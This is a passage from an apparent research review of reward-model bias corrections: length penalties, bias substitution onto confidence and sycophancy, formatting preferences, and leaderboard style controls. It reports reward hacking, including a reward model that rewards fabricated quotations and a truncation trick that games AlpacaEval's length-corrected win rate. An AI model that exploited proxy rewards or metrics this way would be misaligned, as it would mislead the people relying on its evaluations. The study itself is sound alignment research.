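A rough calculation also counts against the idea that accuracy fell only because answers got shorter. If answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 60 tokens in length, the stronger penalty shortened them by 0.57 standard deviations. By the covariance rule, this shift would lower accuracy by 0.15 only if length and correctness had a correlation of about 0.5 among answers to the same question, which would be remarkably strong for short factual guesses.

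GRPO's handling of the penalty is a more promising explanation. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three wrong answers in a group. Without a length penalty, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. With one, the longest correct answer has an advantage of −0.17, so training makes a correct answer less likely. Lamparth and colleagues penalised every answer, so a short, careless answer could score higher than a longer, accurate one. In the mathematics training described in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, wrong answers had no length penalty and the side effects were mild.

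Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalty led to more refusals, which would count as wrong answers. They think this is unlikely, and the confidence figures support them. A model that declines to guess would normally state a low probability, so more refusals should have lowered mean confidence and raised AUROC. Instead, mean confidence rose and AUROC fell.

The reward model has other flaws that might reduce accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit that found the model rewards invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. But the runs without the length penalty optimised the same flawed scores and lost no accuracy, so these flaws could explain the fall in accuracy only if the penalty made them easier to exploit.

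MMLU accuracy stayed the same, which Lamparth and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty did not damage the model's general abilities. MMLU is a limited control because recognising the right option is easier than recalling a name, and a policy cannot shorten a one-letter reply.

Reweighting the unpenalised policy's answers to match the penalised policy's in length could separate these explanations. If accuracy then fell to 0.41, brevity alone would be enough to explain the lower accuracy. If it stayed near 0.56, training must have changed what the model writes at a given length. Feron and his co-author made this kind of calculation for faithfulness, but Lamparth and colleagues report none for accuracy or confidence.

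### The result under each prediction

The result counts as bias substitution whatever made confidence shift, but the two predictions differ on the cause.

Nobody ranked the features for this reward model on these prompts, so the result did not really test the next-in-rank prediction. Confidence could plausibly rank next after length, but so could agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model preferred a user's wrong suggestion on 30.8% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Lamparth and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure could have moved to features they did not track, such as politeness or formatting.

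The covariance prediction requires longer answers to be less confident than shorter ones to the same prompt. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) offers some support, finding that the length of a model's reasoning indicates how uncertain its answer is, even after adjusting for the difficulty of the problem. But it also finds that training a model to reason fundamentally changes the relationship between length and accuracy, so the result may not apply to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Confidence also rose nearly in proportion as length fell, which fits the prediction, but results from two penalties, rounded to 0.01, can't establish that the relationship is linear.

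To confirm their reading, Lamparth and colleagues propose sampling many answers to each prompt from the trained policy and regressing the reward model's scores on stated confidence, comparing only answers to the same prompt and holding length fixed. A positive coefficient would show that the policy could earn reward by sounding surer, while one near zero would undermine the second part of their mechanism.

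This regression would not show which prediction is correct, because under the covariance rule, confidence can rise whether the coefficient is positive or zero. Regressing confidence on length among the unpenalised policy's answers to each prompt would test the covariance prediction directly.

A stronger test would repeat the training with a reward model that no longer penalises hedging. A correction by Fein and colleagues reduces the Skywork model's penalty on hedged correct answers from 27.1 points to 0.8. If confidence still rose by a similar amount under the length penalty, that would support the covariance prediction. If the rise disappeared, the reward for confident wording must have driven it.

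Any such test should also use other models. Lamparth and colleagues tried one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single language model graded all the TriviaQA answers.

### Sycophancy and length

The sycophancy results seem to be a clearer test of the covariance prediction, because Lamparth and colleagues also measured how sycophancy varies with length. They used an existing dataset of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and kept the 2,000 posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Eight language models had written 14,375 open-ended responses to these posts, and another language model had labelled 38.7% of the responses as endorsing what the poster did.

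Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0) in a regression that accounted for differences between models and between posts. This makes sense if telling someone they were wrong takes more explanation than agreeing with them.

The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. In a separate query, the models also gave a one-word verdict on each post. Verdicts that cleared the poster were not reliably associated with longer or shorter open-ended responses (15.0 characters shorter, interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer). The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72.1% of responses.

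If a policy's endorsing answers are shorter, the covariance rule predicts that a length penalty will make them more common. In the GRPO experiment, neither flip rate rose significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the model already flipped so often before training that there was little room for an increase. This explanation is not very convincing, since the regressive flip rate was only 0.58 in the unpenalised runs and could have gone much higher.

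The predicted effect may be too small to detect. The covariance rule gives the change in endorsement per character of shortening as the covariance of the two divided by the variance of length. The stronger penalty removed 34 tokens, or roughly 150 characters. If response length has a standard deviation of 300 to 500 characters, the Reddit figures imply that endorsement would rise by about 2 to 5 percentage points. The intervals for the regressive flip rate range from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 10.

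The two measurements also concern different behaviours, endorsing a stranger's conduct in an advice column and abandoning a correct trivia answer, and a policy may do more of one without doing more of the other. Each of the eight models wrote at most one response per post, so the association compares responses from different models, whereas the covariance rule requires several answers from the same policy. Sampling the twelve trained policies' answers to the Reddit posts would have been a closer test.

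A steady flip rate can also hide a change in sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that the rate depends on both how strongly a challenge moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. If the penalty made answers firmer, the same flip rate would mean more deference. The regressive rate covers only answers that were correct at first, so if the penalised policy lost the facts it knew least well, the remaining correct answers would be harder to overturn. But firmness may matter less than this suggests. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most chat models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

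## Two length corrections that passed their own test

Lamparth and colleagues chose the strengths of their length penalty by hand. A more careful correction would estimate how much of a reward model's score comes from length and remove only that much. Two published methods do this without retraining the reward model, and both did well in their developers' evaluations. When Lamparth and colleagues retested them, one almost eliminated the correlation between score and length across all answers but slightly increased the average size of that correlation among answers to the same prompt.

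### Subtracting a fitted length curve

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) assume that a score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the scores that answers of similar length usually get. If answers of 1,000 characters average 3.0 and answers of 2,000 characters average 4.0, a 2,000-character answer must score more than a point higher than a 1,000-character one to rank above it after the correction.

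The main version uses locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the line, so that a few odd scores do not distort the fit. The corrected score is the original score minus the fitted score at that length. The method needs no new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

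The method also assumes that answers of different lengths are, on average, equally good, so it removes any legitimate advantage of length too.

On RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average. Individual models ranged from losing 1.0 point to gaining 9.2, and strongly biased models gained most. A fixed penalty per character raised accuracy by 2.18 points on average. Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. In all four combinations of language model and reward model, this raised the trained policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. This tested what the policy writes, but did not measure confidence or sycophancy.

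### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state instead of its score. Just before the reward model produces a score, it represents the response as a long vector of numbers, h. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model rewrite them at an average of 477 words. The mean vector for the verbose solutions minus the mean vector for the concise ones gives a direction, p, which they scale to length one. The correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

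corrected h = h − (p·h)p

In most reward models the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, w·h. The corrected score is then

r − (w·p)(p·h)

The method is therefore a penalty on p·h, an internal measure of verbosity, and the reward model's weights set its strength. If the reward model already penalises verbosity, w·p is negative and the correction raises the scores of verbose answers. The covariance rule applies with p·h as the penalised feature. A verbose rewrite may also be more repetitive or more explanatory than the original, in which case the correction changes the reward for those features too.

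### Which biases a single direction can remove

Fein and colleagues looked for several biases in five open reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, weaker one built on the DeBERTa language model.

| Bias | Before correction | After removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured padding, several newer models penalised it | Smaller gap between concise and verbose answers |
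| Hedging | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Smaller penalty in all five models |
| Position in a list of options | Deviations of 2% to 28% between positions | Less variation in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Preferred a user's wrong answer on 24% to 63% of questions the model could otherwise answer | Less agreement with wrong answers, but at a cost such as less agreement with right ones |
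| Style of particular language models | Correlations with reward of 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles | Classed as resistant |

They class the first three biases as tractable and the last two as resistant. A reward model should agree with a user who is right, but its internal state apparently represents useful and harmful agreement along overlapping directions, so removing the harmful kind also damages the useful kind. They measured style by comparing a response's probability under one language model with the median for a panel of others. The average correlation with reward was only about 0.1, but style is mixed up with content and may depend on the prompt.

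Biases that resist correction remain in the reward after developers have fixed the easier ones, so they are natural candidates for a policy to exploit next. Fein and colleagues did not train policies to test this.

They checked that the corrections left the reward models usable. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. The drop was significantly smaller than the 5-point limit they had set as acceptable. That limit is lenient, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

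### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Huang and colleagues fit one curve to answers from many prompts. This removes the pooled correlation between length and score, but an optimiser responds only to the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

In this invented example, two prompts have three answers each. Prompt B's answers are longer and score higher than prompt A's, but within each prompt the answer of middle length scores highest, and length does not correlate with score.

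| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Score | Fitted effect of length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.9 | −1.2 | 3.1 |
| A | 200 | 2.2 | −0.6 | 2.8 |
| A | 300 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| B | 300 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| B | 400 | 4.2 | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| B | 500 | 3.9 | +1.2 | 2.7 |

The pooled correlation is 0.77, and a straight line through all six points rises by 0.6 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero, but it changes the correlation within each prompt from zero to −0.96. Best-of-three sampling used to pick the answer of middle length for each prompt and now picks the shortest. The correction would pass a pooled test even though it has introduced a bias towards short answers.

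This problem affects Fein and colleagues' method less because they contrast long and short answers to the same question, so differences between questions cancel out.

### The re-test with 64 answers per prompt

Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter language model, then selected the answer that each of the same five reward models scored highest. They tested on 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and fitted both corrections on separate prompts.

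On AlpacaEval, the length curve cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation grew from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates of the answers picked after each correction against those picked before it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | With length curve | With direction removed | Win rate, length curve | Win rate, direction removed |
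|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the length curve lowered the correlation with length in every model and left four of them favouring shorter answers, as in the invented example. On GSM8K the error went the other way, and the within-prompt correlation in all four newer models rose from almost zero to between 0.07 and 0.15. The fitted curve must have sloped mostly downwards there, plausibly because hard problems draw longer answers and more mistakes. Subtracting it therefore rewarded length.

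On AlpacaEval, removing the length direction brought the correlation closer to zero in all five models and improved the win rate in four. The gain was largest for DeBERTa, which had the strongest bias. On GSM8K, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. With the length curve, mean accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the Allen model lost 3.6 points.

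The Allen model also had the worst AlpacaEval result, a win rate of only 46.2%, even though removing the direction left it with almost no within-prompt length correlation. A near-zero correlation, even within prompts, therefore doesn't guarantee better answers. This model's slight preference for brevity may have correlated with quality, or another feature may have shifted. Lamparth and colleagues measured no off-target features in this experiment, so they cannot tell.

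The comparison between the two methods deserves some caution. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they were testing their own method against a competitor's. They ran the length curve at its default strength, as Huang and colleagues did, and did not tune it. The win rates are all within two points of 50%, and the length-controlled win rate does not fully remove the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. The finding about pooled and within-prompt correlations is more secure because it does not depend on this measure.

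### Five classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues describe results like these by comparing the policy optimised on the original reward with the one optimised on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward changed and whether the average of any off-target surface feature shifted.

| True reward | No other surface feature shifts | Another surface feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a shift elsewhere |
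| Unchanged | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

In real data, almost no feature has exactly zero covariance with the penalised one, so "unchanged" has to mean unchanged within some margin of error. Whether a correction counts as a clean success depends on that margin and on which features developers track.

The class can also depend on the audit set used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a simulated reward that includes the square of length. With one audit set, the correction removes a positive weight on length, and the result is harmful substitution. With an audit set of much shorter responses, the estimated weight is negative, so the correction adds reward for length. The true reward rises because length and quality are positively correlated in this example.

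### Why an audit set cannot separate them

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on an audit set alone can always distinguish success, success with a shift elsewhere, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every response in the set.

The proof uses the linear-Gaussian model. The proxy reward is length + confidence + quality, the true reward is quality, and the correction removes length. The table shows four cases with β = 1, which share the same reward model, correction and audit set and differ only in the reference policy. In the third case, the correlation between length and quality can be any positive number below 0.5, and 0.1 serves as an example.

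| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a shift elsewhere |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Each audit score is the same in all four cases because the audit doesn't depend on the reference policy. The outcomes differ because the correlations in the policy's own responses determine which other features change when length is no longer rewarded.

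Audits can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that exponential reweighting still works when β is known and the audit set is a good enough sample of the reference policy's own responses. Audit scores can also be informative without being decisive. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with policy performance of 0.75 under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under PPO.

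A companion theorem shows that the class can be determined from the averages of every relevant surface feature and of the true reward, under the policies optimised before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the classes, which depend on exactly those averages. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, but applying it still requires a complete list of surface features and a trustworthy measure of quality. Averages can also miss some changes. If half of a policy's answers became more confident and half became less confident, mean confidence might not change.

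### What the survey of 30 corrections implies

Lamparth and colleagues then applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to show a clean success.

In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting. These include the balanced data Singhal and colleagues tried and, because of the re-test, both length corrections described here. Twelve others reported better outputs from the optimised policy but did not report what happened to a full set of off-target features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's output quality.

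An uncertified correction may have succeeded cleanly, or it may have caused a shift that nobody measured. Most of these works appeared before anyone had proposed the standard. The twelve works with better outputs are still evidence that corrections can help. In one of them, Srivastava and colleagues counted refusals of harmless prompts and found them only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with the uncorrected reward model.

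ODIN, the two-headed reward model, is one of the twelve, and it did no better than the uncorrected reward in two later reimplementations. Bu and colleagues tested it on a different preference dataset, where a judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 31%. Kim and colleagues found a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN, against 19.0% for the uncorrected reward. Their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so their reimplementation may have failed.

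The five failures are not confirmed cases of bias substitution either, because none of the five works tracked off-target features well enough to rule out overcorrection. The survey therefore gives no estimate of how often substitution happens, and the figure of zero certified successes out of 30 reflects what researchers measured more than what their corrections did.

### Recommended tests

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers of a correction do the following:

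- Optimise against the reward model before and after the correction, with best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and compare at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the outputs.
- Estimate quality with a judge whose criteria differ from those of the reward, since a judge that shares them may reward the same flaws.
- Calculate correlations among answers to the same prompt as well as across prompts.
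- Report the spread of scores on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction, because a smaller spread has the same effect as a larger β.
- Use at least two reference policies from different model families, and fit the correction on at least two audit sets, such as one with human labels and one with labels from a language model.

If the true reward falls, they also recommend trying the correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves on the uncorrected reward, the full correction overshot. If none does, the feature was probably carrying real information about quality. Fein and colleagues saw overshooting inside a reward model when they removed directions associated with stated confidence from the Allen model. The correlation between the model's preferred confidence label and correctness rose from 0.27 to 0.33 at half strength but fell to 0.10 at full strength. Lamparth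 and colleagues did not vary the strength in their own re-test, which is another reason they could not classify its failures.

These tests detect a shift after it has happened, but answers sampled before the correction would also provide the within-prompt covariances needed to predict one.

Tracking more features reduces the chance of missing a real shift but raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent features and a 5% false-positive rate for each, at least one will appear to shift by chance about 40% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept such false alarms in order to miss fewer real shifts. They also advise developers who find no shift to claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

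## Formatting preferences and style-adjusted leaderboards

Formatting is an obvious feature to track alongside length, because a program can count headings and bullet points as easily as words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly human voters, GPT-4 and several reward models favour six formats: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure, here are". They then traced how a bias towards bold text and lists passes from the preference data to trained policies.

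### Preferences for six formats

For each format, Zhang and colleagues took 200 responses that contained it and made a copy of each response with the format removed. A judge that ignored the format would prefer the original about half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which GPT-4 and four open preference models preferred the original, with ties counting as half.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
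|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Pairwise Llama 3 8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

GPT-4 favoured every format, while the only preference the four open models shared was for bold. Formatting could also outweigh content, as when GPT-4 reversed its choice between two solutions to a trigonometry problem after Zhang and colleagues added bold text to the one it had rejected. Feuer (2025) reports in *Style Outweighs Substance* that language-model judges generally give more weight to style than to factuality and safety.

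These pairs hold length almost fixed, since removing bold or bullet points leaves the words in place. Length does vary in the evidence about humans, which comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. Bold, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone were more common in the answers that users preferred. But those answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160 for the others, and longer answers have more room for lists.

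OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several other biases. The extra training weakened the preference for bold but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84.0%, which is more than sampling error would explain. The next-in-rank and covariance predictions don't cover this case, because both assume that a correction subtracts something from a fixed reward, whereas retraining can change how a reward model scores every feature.

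### From a few biased pairs to a trained policy

Zhang and colleagues also tested how little data it takes to create a format bias. They removed every response with bold or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of a response won. Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred lists in 51.0% of the matched comparisons. Adding list pairs as 0.14% of the data (at most about 100 pairs) raised this to 71.5%, and adding them as 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Adding bold pairs as 0.7% of the data raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

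A reward model trained on both kinds of biased pair then guided best-of-n sampling from a Llama 3 chat model. As n grew, the share of selected answers with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%, and the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%.

Training had larger effects on a second Llama 3 model that started with much less formatting. Offline DPO used answers sampled once from the starting model, while iterative DPO collected new answers in three rounds and updated the reference policy each time.

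| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The reward model preferred bold and lists about equally in matched pairs (83% and 80%), yet offline DPO raised the share of answers with lists by 18 percentage points and the share with bold by only 4. The starting model's answers already varied in their use of lists, whereas bold was too rare for the reward to have much effect on it until later rounds made it more common.

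Lists also became more common under the reward model trained without formatted examples, even though that model showed almost no preference for or against lists in matched pairs. Under the covariance rule, this can happen if lists tend to appear in answers that score well for another reason. Zhang and colleagues did not hold length fixed in training, so length may have been that reason.

They also adapted ODIN's two heads to formatting. Correcting for bold and lists together reduced the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting all formatted examples instead removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. When they corrected for one format alone, they reported the remaining preference for that format only, so the results don't show whether removing a preference for bold strengthens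 one for lists.

### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

The AlpacaEval win rates in the last table rose threefold under iterative DPO, while scores for mathematics and programming changed little. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a correction for length, but GPT-4 also rates answers more highly when they use bold text and lists, so formatting may account for part of the rise.

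The correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to GPT-4's verdicts:

log-odds of winning = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ

The θ terms are the strengths of the model m and the baseline b. In the length term, d is the difference in length between their answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less and less. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction. Dubois and colleagues calculate the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that φ is 0.5 and a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Length then adds 0.38 to the log-odds, and removing it lowers a 50% win rate to about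 41%.

Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The Arena did not correct its own votes for length at the time, so the result suggests that GPT-4 overvalued length compared with human voters, but does not show how much the voters themselves overvalued it.

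Dubois and colleagues tested whether a developer could still game the score after the correction. When one version of GPT-4 was asked to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. On the corrected leaderboard, an older, terser GPT-4 rose 20 places, and several preference-trained open models fell eight places.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that full-length answers would do well. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. Before the correction, cutting answers short would only have lost comparisons,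 so ranking features by their correlation with the original score would not have revealed this exploit.

Dubois and colleagues name lists as another known bias and note that the same regression could include them, but they corrected only for length.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to its users' votes. In August 2024 its organisers added terms for four style features to the fit (LMSYS, *Does style matter?*, 2024). Each term uses the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a small one. A model's score then reflects how often it wins after accounting for these differences.

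The coefficients measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning. The final column comes from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025), which added emojis and five categories of tone.

| Feature | All four features, 2024 | Formatting only, 2024 | With tone and emojis, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
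| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| Very positive tone | | | 0.029 |
| Emojis | | | −0.004 |

Of the style features, length is the most strongly associated with winning. If one unit is one standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong model's wins about 56% of the time, while an answer with one more unit of lists wins less than 51% of the time. These are only associations, and LMSYS acknowledges that length may accompany real quality, for example when an answer explains its reasoning.

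With style control, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. On difficult prompts, style control raised Llama 3.1 405B from 4th to 3rd.

### Lists as the next feature in rank

These coefficients can be used to predict which feature would grow once length was no longer rewarded. In 2024, lists had the largest coefficient after length, and the largest of all when the fit excluded length, so the use of lists should have increased.

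The covariance prediction is instead that penalising length should make lists rarer, because answers with more lists tend to be longer. Leaving length out of the fit raises the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, since the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. The usual approximation for an omitted variable implies that an answer with one more unit of lists was about 0.3 units longer. The prediction assumes that one policy's answers to a prompt resemble the answers in Arena votes, which come from different models.

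LMSYS corrected the Arena rankings for length and formatting at the same time, so the Arena did not provide a test of how penalising only one affects the other. AlpacaEval corrected for length alone, but neither Dubois and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared the formatting of submitted models before and after the correction.

The available evidence suggests that formatting had been rewarded alongside length from the start. Lists had already become more common under the ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues trained in 2023 without a length correction. Grok-2 mini's fall in rank was also based on votes cast before the Arena applied any controls. Correcting for either length or formatting alone moved it to 15th, although the formatting correction also removes some of the effect of length.

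The order of the features below length was also unstable. By April 2025 headers had overtaken lists, and a very positive tone was almost level with headers. The coefficients show that length is the main feature, but the gaps below it are too small to reliably rank second place without published margins of error.

Chen, Chiang and their co-authors remark that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. Models may have shifted towards tone after the Arena introduced style control, but the paper did not measure tone over time. The Arena also still published an overall ranking without style control, where long and heavily formatted answers kept their advantage. Emojis seemed unlikely to be the next feature exploited, since their coefficient was close to zero.

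### The Llama 4 submission

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced an Arena score of 1417, which put it second according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", as the announcement quoted by Willison (2025) stated, not the released model. The Arena, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and changed its submission rules. It said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

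The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), though neighbouring models often had only marginally different scores. When Chen, Chiang and their co-authors controlled for style and tone together, the experimental version and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while Claude 3.7 rose. Style and tone therefore explain part of the experimental version's success. The 30-place gap between the two versions does not show how much, because Meta may have changed other things between them.

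Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the Arena in the month before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The Arena did not require developers to publish every variant's score. Choosing the best of 27 amounts to best-of-n sampling with models in place of answers. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

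Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data could raise a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. They treat this as evidence of overfitting, although some of the gain could be real improvement on the kinds of prompts users send. Several of them work for Cohere, which submits its own models to the Arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of their figures, including the share of open models, which it puts at 40.9%.

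### Developers choosing among models

A training algorithm responds to differences among answers to the same prompt, whereas a developer choosing among finished models selects on differences between the models. A cheerful tone can therefore spread because the highest-scoring model happened to be cheerful. When developers select this way, the result depends on how features covary across models, and covariances measured within a single policy may not predict it.

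Developers can also read the Arena's published coefficients and train a model on whatever still wins votes, even if the current model rarely does it. This makes the next-in-rank prediction more plausible for developers than for an algorithm such as PPO. But leaderboard changes mix deliberate training, selection among variants and real improvement, so they can't show which of these made a style more common.

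### Later corrections

Researchers, including Lamparth and colleagues in their re-test of length corrections, were still using AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate in 2026. Style control had become the default view of the Arena's text leaderboard by October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that has also adopted the approach, with controls for length, formatting and loading time.

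Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the organisers left style control out of the default ranking for search, because style affected votes differently there. In September they began marking scores from anonymous pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. In May 2026 they started counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been using. The organisers added a term for each bias. These biases came from how the site collected votes, so they are not evidence that developers had moved on to another feature.

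In July 2026 the Arena launched AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of votes to rank new models in under an hour. The Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 with live scores and recommends the method for shortlisting candidates. A developer who follows this advice selects models by a learned proxy for human preference, which brings the leaderboard closer to the training setting. The organisers measured the correlation on models released after April 2026. Most of these were presumably released before developers could select by AutoEval's score, so the correlation may weaken once they do.

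## Rewards built from many attributes

Most of the corrections described so far targeted one or two features. Developers could instead build the reward from everything they care about, such as accuracy, completeness, relevance and tone, hoping to leave the policy nothing to exploit. Whether this works depends partly on what happens to the attributes they still leave out.

### Attributes missing from the reward

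Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people value, only some of which the reward includes. They make three main assumptions:

- More of any attribute is better for people, and more of any included attribute earns more reward.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases.
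- Each attribute has a minimum.

They prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its minimum, because the optimiser could otherwise trade what was left for more reward. The harm can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must have a low enough minimum. The result holds whether the reward includes one attribute out of ten or nine.

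In an invented example, an answer of fixed length has two attributes, completeness (a) and accuracy (b). More of one leaves less room for the other, so a + b cannot exceed zero. Quality is −2^(−a) − 2^(−b), so each extra unit of an attribute adds half as much quality as the one before. The reward counts only completeness.

| Completeness | Accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
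| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 4 | −4 | −16.06 |

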